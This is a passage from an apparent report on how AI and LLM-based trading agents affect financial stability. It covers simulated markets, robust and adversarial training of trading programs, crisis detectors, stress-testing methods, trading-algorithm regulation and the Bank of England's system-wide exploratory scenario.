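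Instructions matter at least as much. With one standard prompt, Luna's agents had no effect on the 2010-sized crash. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five different investor personalities, including a trend follower, 400 Luna agents deepened it from 9.2% to 12.7%. The variety added sellers who had not been there before, although variety is supposed to make a market safer. In *Ex Machina*, removing all mention of funds and investing from the prompt made the LLM investors less likely to redeem. Real firms keep most of their prompts secret, so researchers cannot simply test those.

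The effect of a given number of agents depends on the depth of the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which they compare to a thinly traded stock. With twice as many value traders, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the large crash from 4.6% to 8.6%, which was still a smaller fall than in the original market without agents. It would take far more than 400 agents to have the same effect on a heavily traded share.

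Results for one model may not apply to its successor, or even to another model from the same year, as the gap between Luna and DeepSeek shows. None of the studies tested a long crisis in which agents trade with borrowed money and face repeated demands for cash. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more under stress, an assumption its own theory depends on. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

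The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is building its own simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June, will compare asset managers that follow fixed rules with ones run by LLMs, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS has not yet reported any results. Because the project is about how managers divide money between investments, its results may be more useful for understanding whether funds come to own the same assets before a crisis than how they would sell them during one.

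## Training on synthetic crises

Developers train programs on artificial crises, whether generated or simulated, in four main ways. Programs trained in different ways can make opposite decisions even when the crises are the same. Robust training means training a program to perform well across a set of possible environments, often including the worst of them.

### Four ways to use artificial crises

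Suppose a position earns 1% in a normal period and loses 30% in a crisis. If a share *p* of periods are crises, the average return in per cent is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 30 = 1 − 31*p*.

The position breaks even when *p* is 1/31, or about 3.2%. The developer believes *p* is between 0.5% and 5%, and the program has to learn whether to hold the position.

**Data augmentation** adds artificial crises to the recorded data and then trains as usual. Suppose holding earns 1 point in a normal period and loses 30 in a crisis. Over a record of 99 normal periods and one crisis, holding earns 99 − 30 = 69 points. Adding two synthetic crises reduces the total to 9, and adding a third reduces it to −21, so the program learns to hold nothing. The number of added crises therefore determines whether the program learns to hold, perhaps without the developer noticing. The developer can reweight the cases to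 restore any crisis frequency, but then has to choose that frequency.

**Domain randomisation** changes the simulator's settings at random between training runs so that the program cannot rely on one version of the market. The program learns whatever does best on average across those settings. If the simulator draws *p* evenly between 0.5% and 5%, the average is 2.75% and holding earns about 0.15% a period, so the program learns to hold.

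**Worst-case optimisation** looks for the policy *π* with the best result in the least favourable environment *u* of a set *U*:

max over *π* of [min over *u* in *U* of E(return of *π* in *u*)].

The worst environment for a holder is *p* = 5%, where the position loses 0.55% a period, so the program holds nothing. If *p* is actually 1%, the program forgoes a return of about 0.7% every period. If the developer had ended the set at 3%, holding would have earned 0.07% even in the worst case, and the same method would have produced a program that holds. The crisis record rarely determines where the set should end, since two crises in 50 years are compatible with yearly rates from 0.5% to 14%.

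**Adversarial training** uses a second program, the adversary, to find bad environments. The adversary sets the market conditions, and its reward is the trading program's loss. Against a program that holds the position, it learns to set *p* at 5%. Against one that bets on a crisis by selling the position short, it learns to set *p* at 0.5%, where the bet loses about 0.85% a period. The trading program ends up holding nothing, as in worst-case optimisation. An adversary is more useful when the simulator has too many settings to check every combination. But it learns by trial and error, so it can miss the worst combination, and the developer still has to limit what it may change.

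A milder criterion minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between the program's return and the best return possible at the true *p*. Holding 61% of the full position keeps regret to at most 0.33 points for any *p* between 0.5% and 5%. This avoids an all-or-nothing position, but the answer still depends on both ends of the range.

### Random settings compared with an adversary

Much of the research on robust trading concerns market makers, traders who continuously offer to both buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Their main risk is the inventory of shares they accumulate when most other traders want to sell. Spooner and Savani applied adversarial training to this problem in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

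In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) compared several kinds of training in a simulated market with six adjustable settings, including the price trend, the amount of trading and how far each trade moves the price. They scored each program by the average of its worst 10% of results. The harsh market in the table has a strong upward trend, little trading and a large price impact.

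| Training | Standard market | Harsh market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings only | 3.9 | −4.9 |
| Random settings | 9.4 | −1.4 |
| Adversary controlling three settings | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Adversary controlling all six, plus sequence network | 14.6 | 10.7 |

Random settings did slightly better than the three-setting adversary in the standard market and much worse in the harsh one, probably because Yang and Xu drew them from bell curves centred on the standard market, so harsh combinations were rare. All the programs received the same number of recent observations, but the one in the last row also had an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, to interpret them, so its lead may not come from the stronger adversary. Training only on standard settings gave the worst result even in the standard market, which suggests that varied settings helped the programs learn in general as well as making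 them more robust.

The harsh market lies at the edge of the ranges that Yang and Xu used in training, not beyond them. This is a common limitation. A test is most informative about the next crisis if its conditions differ from the training scenarios, the market reacts to the program's trades, and the results include trading costs.

### An adversary that changes the economy

In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained programs to trade nine exchange-traded funds that track commodities, currencies and American share indices. Once a day, a program bets on a rise, bets on a fall or stays out. A generative adversarial network produces artificial prices from past prices and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. An adversary shifts those indicators by limited amounts to reduce the trading program's profit.

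The trading program is not given data on the shifts, so it has to infer the state of the market from prices. Each side trains against an average of the other's past policies, which stops the two from endlessly adjusting to each other's latest policy.

Xia and colleagues trained on data up to 2017, used data from 2018 to 2020 to choose between versions, and tested on data from 2021 to 2024. The table shows their results averaged over the nine funds.

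| Method | Yearly return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −0.2% | 36% |
| Q-learning on recorded data | 9.7% | 25% |
| Adversary without the generator | 8.9% | 21% |
| Generator with random shifts | 12.0% | 23% |
| Generator with the adversary | 16.5% | 18% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in what shifts the indicators. The adversary improved the return on all nine funds. That is encouraging, but the results amount to far fewer than nine independent tests, because they all cover the same four years and three of the funds follow American shares.

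The study presents its method as a solution for extreme events like the pandemic, but its test period excludes the crash of March 2020, which fell in the years used to choose between versions of the method. Its pandemic example is a single fund, for industrial metals, in the volatile markets of 2022. Over the whole test period, the new method earned 26% a year on that fund, compared with 14% for Q-learning and 7% for the adversary without the generator. The rapid interest rate rises of 2022 were unlike most of the training data, so this is a fair test of adapting to a new economic climate, though not of trading through a financial panic.

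The generated prices respond to economic indicators but not to the program's own trades, which is reasonable for a small investor in large funds. Xia and colleagues include transaction fees in the program's reward but do not give the rate.

### Caution and liquidity in March 2020

In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested worst-case optimisation on a real panic, using a market maker that sets its prices and quantities once a minute. A model fitted to past data forecasts the distribution of outcomes for the next minute. The program then considers every distribution within a certain distance of that forecast and chooses the quotes that do best under the worst of them.

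The distance measures how much probability moves between outcomes and how far it moves. For example, moving 1% of the probability from "no change" to "a 2% fall" counts as twice the distance of moving it to "a 1% fall". A larger radius allows forecasts to be more distorted. Another setting controls whether the worst case concentrates on a few terrible outcomes or spreads over many. Chen and colleagues found that this setting affected the program's behaviour more than the radius did.

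The models were trained on 144 days of 2019, tuned on the 48 trading days up to 28 February 2020 (the validation period), and tested on the next 48. The table shows the Sharpe ratio, the average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit. Each robust column uses the settings with either the highest profit or the highest Sharpe ratio in the validation period.

| Share | Trading | Ordinary program | Robust (best profit) | Robust (best Sharpe) |
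|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Heavy | 1.87 | 4.55 | 5.52 |
| Tesla | Heavy | 1.57 | 2.41 | 3.95 |
| Twilio | Light | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.27 |
| McCormick | Light | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Robust training helped a lot with the two heavily traded shares, had mixed results for Twilio and didn't help with McCormick. The robust programs reduced their risk mainly by offering to trade smaller quantities. Apple received about 56 buy orders a minute in 2020, compared with fewer than three for McCormick, so a cautious market maker could still find buyers for excess Apple shares.

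Caution also reduced profits in calm markets. In a separate test on late 2019, the Tesla program with the best validation Sharpe ratio had three times the ordinary program's ratio but earned 79% less. This is the same trade-off as in the worked example, where a program that holds nothing avoids every crisis but misses every gain.

The training data came entirely from 2019, when markets were calmer than in the test crisis. The settings did benefit from some crisis data, however, because the sell-off had begun by the last week of February. The study accounts for a charge on each trade and the cost of selling leftover shares at the end of the day. Doubling the number of leftover shares multiplies the cost of selling them by 2.8.

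The prices, however, are recordings and do not react to the program's trades. The chance that someone accepts the program's offer depends only on how far the offer is from the middle of the market. In a real panic, faster or better-informed traders often sell to a market maker just before the price drops, a problem known as adverse selection. The simulation leaves this out, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so all the programs would probably have earned less in the real market of March 2020.

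### More practice on hard scenarios

A developer can also keep the simulator's random scenarios but have the program practise the difficult ones more often. Moret and Lillo (2026) tried this in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, using a simulated order book where buyers dominate for a while, then sellers. Each stretch lasts about 60 market orders on average, and the chance that the next market order is a purchase lies between 20% and 80%.

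A program trained on balanced buying and selling lost money when the flow kept switching direction, because it repeatedly reached its inventory limit on the wrong side. With its average profit in a balanced market set to 100, it lost 39. A new program, trained on switching flow and given a running estimate of the flow's direction, made 37 on the same scale. It stayed profitable when the average stretch in one direction was four times as long as in training, which is modest evidence that it had learned more than the training scenarios.

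Moret and Lillo then trained this program for 2,000 more rounds on a pool of 256 scenarios. Each scenario has a difficulty score, which rises when the program earns little or builds up a large inventory. Harder scenarios come up more often, though none may exceed 5% of the draws. Every 500 rounds, new scenarios replace the easiest tenth.

In a test where the length of stretches varied unpredictably, extra training concentrated on hard scenarios produced a mean profit 9.4% higher than the same amount of extra training on scenarios drawn evenly. The gain was 7.0% in a test where successive stretches also tended to go the same way. Compared with the program before any extra training, the gains were about 14% and 17%, so extra training on evenly drawn scenarios accounts for roughly 4% and 9%, and the focus on hard scenarios for the rest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so luck may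 explain part of the difference.

The test scenarios were new, but they came from the same two random models that supplied the training pool. The result shows that training on hard examples of a known problem improves performance on that problem. Other traders' orders arrive at random whatever the program does, so its quotes affect the queue of orders but never cause panic selling. The profits also exclude fees and the cost of closing the final position, which could matter for a strategy that earns a little on each of many trades.

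### Stepping back when conditions are unfamiliar

Robust training prepares a program for the environments its developer thought to include. Alternatively, the developer can accept that any such set will miss some conditions, and have the program recognise them and do something safer, such as reducing its positions, stopping trading or calling a person.

A simple detector measures how far the current inputs are from the most similar cases in the training data and raises an alarm when that distance is greater than 99.9% of the distances seen in ordinary markets. It will give a false alarm about every four years if it checks once a day, but every two or three trading days if it checks once a minute. A fast program therefore needs a much stricter threshold or a fallback that costs little.

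The earlier position shows how much a detector could be worth. Suppose an alarm is on in 5% of periods and the program can exit the position at no cost before the loss.

| Policy | Average return if *p* is 1% | Average return if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 0.69% | −0.55% |
| Never hold (worst-case policy) | 0% | 0% |
| Hold unless alarmed, alarm catches 60% of crises | 0.83% | 0.33% |
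| Hold unless alarmed, alarm no better than chance | 0.66% | −0.52% |

A good detector performs better than both simple policies. A useless one does very little harm when crises are rare but gives almost no protection when they are common, and the developer may not find out whether the detector works until a crisis comes.

This detector would miss some crises. Before the losses of August 2007, prices looked normal, and the danger came from how many funds held the same shares. Because the detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, it can pick up a change in how often situations arise, but not a change in the outcomes they lead to.

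Switching between specialised programs has a similar weakness. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes a method that looks up the past market conditions most similar to today's and has a language model select the trading program that did best in them. In a stock market test, the method returned 34%, compared with 26% for the best single program. Asadi and Safabakhsh warn that learned switches become unreliable in conditions absent from training. A detector that reacts slowly also keeps the wrong program running, while one that reacts too quickly causes needless switching. Their own method always finds a closest match, however poor, so a developer would need to treat a poor match as a warning.

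**Reducing positions.** A market maker can withdraw from the market by not quoting. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) gave adversarially trained market makers the option to refuse to quote, or to offer only to buy or only to sell. In simulations, this improved returns, Sharpe ratios or both, and some of the programs still quoted 99.9% of the time. Exchange rules allow such pauses within limits. The London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of continuous trading in the mandatory period, while Deutsche Börse's cash market requires 50% of daily trading hours on a monthly average and lifts the duty in exceptional circumstances. But the programs learned from simulated markets when to refuse, so they may not recognise dangers that were missing from the simulation.

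Withdrawing from the market is harder for the pension fund because it already owns £100 million of shares. To reduce its position, it would have to sell while prices are falling, which is the decision it doesn't trust its program to make. If it stops trading, it keeps the shares and their risk. Holding the shares worked well in Wang and Saxena's brief simulated crashes but would be costly in a long decline.

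A fast trading program needs an automatic first response to a crisis, such as cancelling its open orders and sending no new ones, because a person may take too long to step in. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, the steepest fall took less than five minutes. Someone called in when it began would have had to learn what the program held, work out whether the cause was news or a fault, and choose what to do. If that took ten minutes, the fall would have been over. Once the program has stopped trading, a person can decide when to restart it.

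Handover is more practical in slower crises. The pension fund's managers could take an hour to decide whether to sell, and days to decide what to do in a long decline. They might still be slow, as Nomura and Credit Suisse were with Archegos. Staffing is also a problem, because a trader who can cope with occasional alarms from 20 programs may face alarms from all 20 at once in a crisis. The trader will also have had little recent practice if the programs have handled every ordinary day for years.

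A limit on position size avoids these delays because the firm sets it in advance. If the position in the example is a tenth of the fund, a 30% loss on it costs the fund 3%, even if the detector fails or nobody answers the alarm.

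## Stress tests for a single algorithm or firm

A limit on position size protects a firm only if the firm can roughly estimate how much the position could lose. A stress test produces such an estimate by calculating how a severe scenario would affect an algorithm, a firm or a whole financial system. It doesn't require the probability of a crisis, which is hard to estimate from so few examples. But someone has to choose the scenario, and most methods for choosing one rely on past data.

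### Historical, hypothetical and reverse tests

A historical test applies past market moves to current holdings. For example, the pension fund could calculate what the falls of autumn 2008 would do to its £100 million of shares. Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti (2017), in *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing*, call this approach objective but warn that old events may not be relevant to today's conditions.

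A hypothetical test uses market moves that have not happened, such as a 30% fall in shares during a week when government bonds also lose 10%. It can therefore include new dangers. But Gao and colleagues point out that it depends heavily on expert judgement, and that managers struggle to interpret the result when nobody knows how likely the event is.

A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous loss and asks which scenario would most plausibly cause it.

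Stress tests became much more important after 2008, partly because ordinary risk measures had failed. Gao and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve analysis of banks' value-at-risk, the loss they should exceed on only one day in 100. Banks' average losses never exceeded this level between December 2003 and April 2007, but did so six times between June 2007 and March 2008, when about two would have been normal.

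### Severe but plausible

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, asks for severe but plausible scenarios. *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) defines a severe scenario as one that should have an adverse effect if it happens, and a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible probability.

The severity of a stress scenario depends on what the firm holds. A collapse in share prices is severe for a pension fund but profitable for a fund that has sold shares short. The scenario's plausibility depends on the size of each market move and on how likely the moves are to happen together. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) observes that risk managers generally set the size of each shock separately, so the combination can be far less likely than any single shock.

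The usual measure of joint plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how far a scenario is from average after allowing for how the variables normally move together:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

Here *x* lists the moves in the scenario, *μ* lists the average moves, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario. For two variables with correlation *ρ*, whose moves are *a* and *b* standard deviations from average, the formula becomes

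*d*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

Suppose shares and government bonds have had a correlation of −0.6, so bonds have tended to rise when shares fell. If shares fall by three standard deviations and bonds rise by three, *d*² is (9 − 10.8 + 9)/0.64 = 11.25 and the distance is 3.35. If both fall by three, *d*² is (9 + 10.8 + 9)/0.64 = 45 and the distance is 6.7. The last column of the table shows the same scenarios with a correlation of +0.3.

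| Scenario | Distance if *ρ* = −0.6 | Distance if *ρ* = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares down 3, bonds up 3 | 3.35 | 5.07 |
| Both down 3 | 6.71 | 3.72 |

*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) explains that if moves follow a normal distribution, their squared distance from average follows a chi-squared distribution. With two variables, the chance of a move at least a distance *d* from average, in any direction, is e^(−*d*²/2). That gives about one day in 280 for a distance of 3.35 and one in six billion for 6.7. Yet shares and government bonds fell together for part of March 2020 and again in April 2025. A bank that rejected every scenario beyond a distance of 5 would have excluded a joint fall that it needed to test.

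Assuming heavier tails solves only part of the problem. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) notes that the measure suits any elliptical distribution, meaning one where equally probable scenarios form ellipses. Student's t distribution is elliptical and has heavier tails than the normal. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it would produce a distance of 6.7 or more about once in 550 days. But the joint fall would still rank as much less plausible than the fall in shares alone, because the ranking comes from the correlation.

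Adding a separate crisis regime changes the ranking far more. Suppose investors rush for cash on 2% of days, and on those days both markets are three times as volatile as usual and have a correlation of +0.6. The joint fall is then only about three times less likely than the fall in shares with a rise in bonds, compared with about 20 million times less likely under the single normal distribution. The developer would have to estimate the frequency of such days, and the correlation on them, from very few crises.

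The same problem can arise when software helps managers improve their scenarios. The tool in *A Triptych Approach* suggests a more plausible version of any scenario that scores as too unlikely. Given a scenario in which shares and bonds fall together, a tool fitted to the older data would tend to suggest a smaller fall in bonds, or even a rise.

### Searching for the worst plausible case

A manager who picks scenarios by hand may miss the most damaging one. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) instead define a region of plausible scenarios and search it for the one that causes the largest loss.

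Suppose the pension fund also owns £100 million of government bonds. A fall of one standard deviation over a month is 5% for shares and 2% for bonds, so it costs £5 million or £2 million. With a correlation of −0.6, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's monthly result is

√(5² + 2² − 2 × 0.6 × 5 × 2) = £4.1 million.

For a simple portfolio like this, the worst loss within a distance *k* is *k* times that standard deviation. If *k* is 4, the worst loss is £16.5 million, from an 18% fall in shares and a 2% rise in bonds. The joint fall of three standard deviations would cost £21 million, but it lies outside the region. At a correlation of +0.3, the worst loss within the same distance is £23.7 million, with both markets falling.

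If the region has to contain 99% of the probability, its radius grows with the number of variables, from 3.0 with two to 4.8 with ten. Adding eight variables unrelated to the portfolio, such as the price of coffee, would therefore raise the fund's worst loss from £12.5 million to £19.9 million. Breuer and colleagues avoid this by limiting the distance instead of the probability that the region contains.

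They also show that the most plausible way to complete a scenario that specifies only some of the moves is to set each remaining variable to its expected value given those moves. If shares fall by three standard deviations, a correlation of −0.6 implies that bonds rise by 1.8 standard deviations. The distance is then 3.0, compared with 3.75 if bonds stay unchanged. This is more consistent than leaving bonds out, but it assumes that the bonds will protect the fund.

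One way to relax that assumption is to search over correlations too. *A factor-model approach* treats the quantities that determine correlations as uncertain and searches within a given distance of their average for the values that maximise a portfolio's value-at-risk. Such a test could include a scenario in which bonds stop protecting the fund, if past correlations have varied enough to make that change seem plausible.

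Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, search over whole probability distributions. They look for the largest expected loss among all distributions within a certain divergence of the estimated one. A common choice is relative entropy, which for distributions *q* and *p* is

*D*(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log[*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)].

If the estimated chance of a crisis is 4%, a limit of 0.055 on the relative entropy would allow a chance of up to 12%, enough to change the pension fund's decision from hold to sell. But relative entropy is infinite if the alternative model *q* gives any probability to an event to which the original model *p* assigns zero probability, so the search can make a recorded type of crisis more likely but cannot add a type that *p* excludes.

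### Starting from a ruinous loss

In reverse stress testing, the analyst fixes the loss and looks for its most plausible cause, rather than fixing the plausibility and looking for the largest loss. Scenarios of equal plausibility can be drawn as ellipses around the average outcome, with less plausible scenarios on larger ellipses. The most plausible ruinous scenario is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the line of ruinous losses.

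If a loss of £21 million would be ruinous for the pension fund, the most plausible cause is a 23% fall in shares with a 2.5% rise in bonds, at a distance of 5.1. This result usefully points to the fund's dependence on shares. But a fund that looked only at this result might buy more government bonds as protection and lose more if both markets fell.

*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore adds sets of alternatives to the single most likely scenario. One set contains ruinous scenarios close to it, and another contains ones nearly as likely. For the pension fund, accepting distances of up to 5.5 would add a scenario in which shares fall 19% and bonds fall 1.6%. The fund would then see that a loss of this size doesn't require bonds to rise, although the full joint fall would still be missing.

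Analysts can also work more directly from past observations. In 2015, Glasserman, Kang and Kang proposed a method for doing this that Deo places among the main approaches to reverse stress testing. It averages the market moves on days when the portfolio lost more than some threshold. It then uses empirical likelihood, which reweights the observations instead of assuming a particular distribution, to estimate a range of uncertainty around that average.

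The average is more extreme than the most likely scenario, because some losses go well past the threshold. The method therefore scales the average down by a factor that depends on the thickness of the tail. With a tail index of 3, for example, the average loss beyond a high threshold is 1.5 times the threshold, so the analyst would multiply the average moves by two-thirds. The analyst can also use the tail estimate to extend the scenario to losses larger than any in the data.

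Averages can mislead when large losses have different causes. If bonds rose 4% in half of the worst months and fell 4% in the other half, the average would show no change, which happened in none of those months. The justification for the scaling also assumes an elliptical distribution, which has no such separate groups.

*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) then estimates how markets vary around the chosen scenario by calculating covariances from the 5% of past days closest to it. With 20 years of data, that leaves about 250 days, many of which may still be far milder than the scenario. The method also measures closeness using covariances from the whole period, so calm markets influence which days count as similar to a crisis.

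### Designing shocks for a trading book

A bank's trading book, the positions it holds for trading, can depend on thousands of prices and interest rates. The Federal Reserve publishes shocks to around 20,000 of them each year for its own tests. In *Designing Market Shock Scenarios* (Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond describe a way to cover many dangers with a few scenarios:

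1. Choose a few primary variables that describe the state of markets, and draw thousands of combinations of shocks to them from past data.
2. Extend each combination to a larger group of secondary variables with quantile regressions, which estimate how one variable moves in the tail of another's distribution instead of on average.
3. Fill in all the remaining variables with copulas, models of how variables move together.
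4. Estimate the profit or loss at each bank in each quarter, and keep the scenarios that fall in its worst 1%.
5. Group similar scenarios and keep one from each group.

Managers can also adjust the secondary variables to fit a story, such as a regional crisis that drives up commodity prices. Step 4 matters because nobody knows in advance whether a bank would lose from a rise or a fall in interest rates, and its position may reverse by the next quarter. In a trial on interest rates, a few scenarios captured severe risks.

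Abdymomunov and colleagues do not assume an elliptical distribution, but they take the primary shocks and the links between variables from past data. A bank would have to use judgement to add a break in those links.

Their method also assumes that banks cannot sell positions or change their hedges while the shock unfolds. This is a reasonable simplification for a bank with large positions that are hard to sell, but it excludes the algorithm's decisions from the test. Two banks with the same holdings would get the same result, even if one bank's algorithm would hold them and the other's would sell everything at the lowest price.

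### Legal tests for trading algorithms

Tests of the algorithm itself are a legal duty in Britain and the European Union. Both use a regulation that the EU published in 2017 and Britain kept after leaving. Under Article 10 of the current British text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must check every year that its trading systems and controls can withstand "increased order flows or market stresses". The article specifies two tests:

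- a message test, at twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months
- a trading test, at twice the highest volume of trading the firm reached in the same period.

The test loads depend on the firm's recent activity. A firm that ran its test every December would have used data from June to December in both 2019 and 2020. The March 2020 panic would not have affected either test, although the firm could have chosen to test beyond the minimum.

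Article 5 requires a firm to have methods to ensure that a new or substantially changed algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working effectively in stressed markets. The firm must have these methods before it uses the algorithm. The regulation does not specify a test scenario or a measure of success. It does require some safeguards in case the tests miss something, including price limits, maximum order sizes and the ability to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. Firms must also adjust their risk limits as market liquidity changes.

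ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) offers non-binding guidance on the European version. ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward but the trading test more complex, because it covers everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade. ESMA therefore asks for reasonable assurance that systems can handle the doubled volume. The briefing's guidance on how to run stress tests gives details only for these capacity tests.

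ESMA's advice on retraining is more relevant to learning algorithms. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. A program that updates itself every night could pass its annual test in January and behave quite differently by June.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money carry out these duties. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on past periods of stress, and some on both. The better firms deliberately chose stressed periods and quickly added new ones as they occurred. Other firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's tests.

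All ten firms in the review had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required two of them to provide attestations, which are formal confirmations. The review covered compliance and did not measure how well the algorithms would trade in a crisis, so a firm with a clean result might still have a program that sells at the wrong time.

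### Model-risk rules

Banks also have to manage model risk, the danger of losses from decisions that rely on a model's output. American regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets. It recommends testing models on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, comparing their predictions with outcomes, and having independent experts challenge their assumptions.

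The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly evolving. If a bank faced the pension fund's decision, the guidance would cover a supervised model that estimates the chance of a crisis but not an LLM agent that reads the news and sells. It probably wouldn't cover a simple rule to sell after a 5% fall either. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

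This American guidance concerns whether a model's estimates are sound, while Article 10 of the British and European testing rules sets a precise load for trading systems. For trading, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority published separate model-risk principles for banks in 2023.

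The Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. A bank can do this for its own models, but it usually cannot find out whether a competitor's models rely on the same data.

### When other firms' algorithms react

Capacity, trading behaviour and financial loss need separate tests, because a program can pass one and fail another. All three results can prove too optimistic in a crisis because of how other firms react.

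**Capacity.** Suppose a firm's busiest recent day brought 10 million messages, so it tests its system with 20 million. In a panic, other firms' programs may cancel and replace orders so often that 30 million messages arrive. The firm could then lose track of its orders even though it had met the legal standard. Having enough capacity also doesn't improve a program's decisions, and a system that can process twice the usual volume can sell twice as much into a falling market.

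In the earlier example of a fall that feeds on itself, a 5% shock led to a total fall of 5/(1 − 0.8*m*) per cent, where *m* was the share of the market held by algorithms that sold as prices fell. If a firm with 1% of the market tests its program alone, it will find a total fall of 5.04% and may reasonably conclude that the program does not cause disorder. If 90 such firms use similar programs, each can get this result, but together they will turn the shock into a fall of 17.9%.

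A historical replay would miss even the firm's own small effect. A reactive simulation can include the other 89 firms only if the developer knows or guesses that they exist.

**Financial loss.** Suppose the same firm holds £100 million of index futures, with £10 million of capital and £6 million of cash. It has to pay losses on the futures in cash, usually within a day.

| Market held by similar programs | Total fall | Loss | Result |
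|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.04% | £5.0 million | Firm pays from its cash |
| 50% | 8.3% | £8.3 million | Firm has enough capital but runs out of cash |
| 90% | 17.9% | £17.9 million | Firm is insolvent |

In the middle case, the firm would have to borrow or sell assets to raise cash, and selling would push prices down further. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from multi-firm review of liquidity risk management* (2025) reports that trading firms suffered sudden outflows during the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the spike in nickel prices, partly because of demands for more collateral. A test that measured only capital would have missed these outflows.

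A firm could run a reverse stress test on similar programs instead of on prices, by asking how much of the market they would have to hold to ruin the firm. In this example, the firm runs out of cash once they hold about 21% of the market, and out of capital at about 63%. These thresholds are a more useful warning than a single loss figure, but they depend on the feedback strength of 0.8. At 0.4, the firm would not run out of cash until similar programs held 42%, and it would still have capital left even if they held the whole market. A single firm is unlikely to be able to measure either the feedback strength or the share held by similar programs, but a supervisor that gives many firms the same scenario can at least compare what they would sell.

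## Stress tests of the whole financial system

A firm that passes its own stress test has usually assumed that someone else will buy what it needs to sell, which can be reasonable for each firm but false when they all sell at once. In a Bank of England exercise in 2023 and 2024, banks were willing to take on about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds in a crisis. Pension schemes and related funds planned to sell about £4 billion, insurers £1.5 billion, and other investment funds and the banks themselves £1 billion each. Any one of these groups could have found a buyer, but together they wanted to sell £7.5 billion.

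In the exercise, called the system-wide exploratory scenario, about 50 firms considered the same hypothetical crisis and reported what they would do. Their answers recorded how today's participants plan to react, including to one another. Data from past crises do not include this information.

### How the Bank of England's exercise worked

In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) calls the exercise the first of its kind in the world. Earlier system-wide studies by central banks mostly used models without input from firms. Ordinary stress tests use input from firms but leave out how the firms affect each other.

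The participating firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. The participants accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds).

In the scenario, which lasted ten working days, a geopolitical shock raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points and the extra yield on corporate bonds by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund later defaulted. The Bank supplied daily paths for about 40 prices and interest rates. The rise in gilt yields was slightly smaller than in Britain's gilt crisis of 2022, and the corporate bond move was about the same as in March 2020. The size of the shock was therefore based largely on past crises, although the scenario combined moves from different ones.

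In the first round, firms other than banks calculated their losses and cash needs for each day and explained how they would respond. Banks reported how much they would buy and lend. According to the Bank of England's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario*, replies were due by January 2024. The Bank then compared the replies, added estimates for firms outside the exercise, and looked for plans that could not all succeed.

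In the second round, the Bank told firms where their expectations clashed. It also made the corporate bond shock larger and credit scarcer, to reflect what firms had said they would do, and asked whether they would change their plans.

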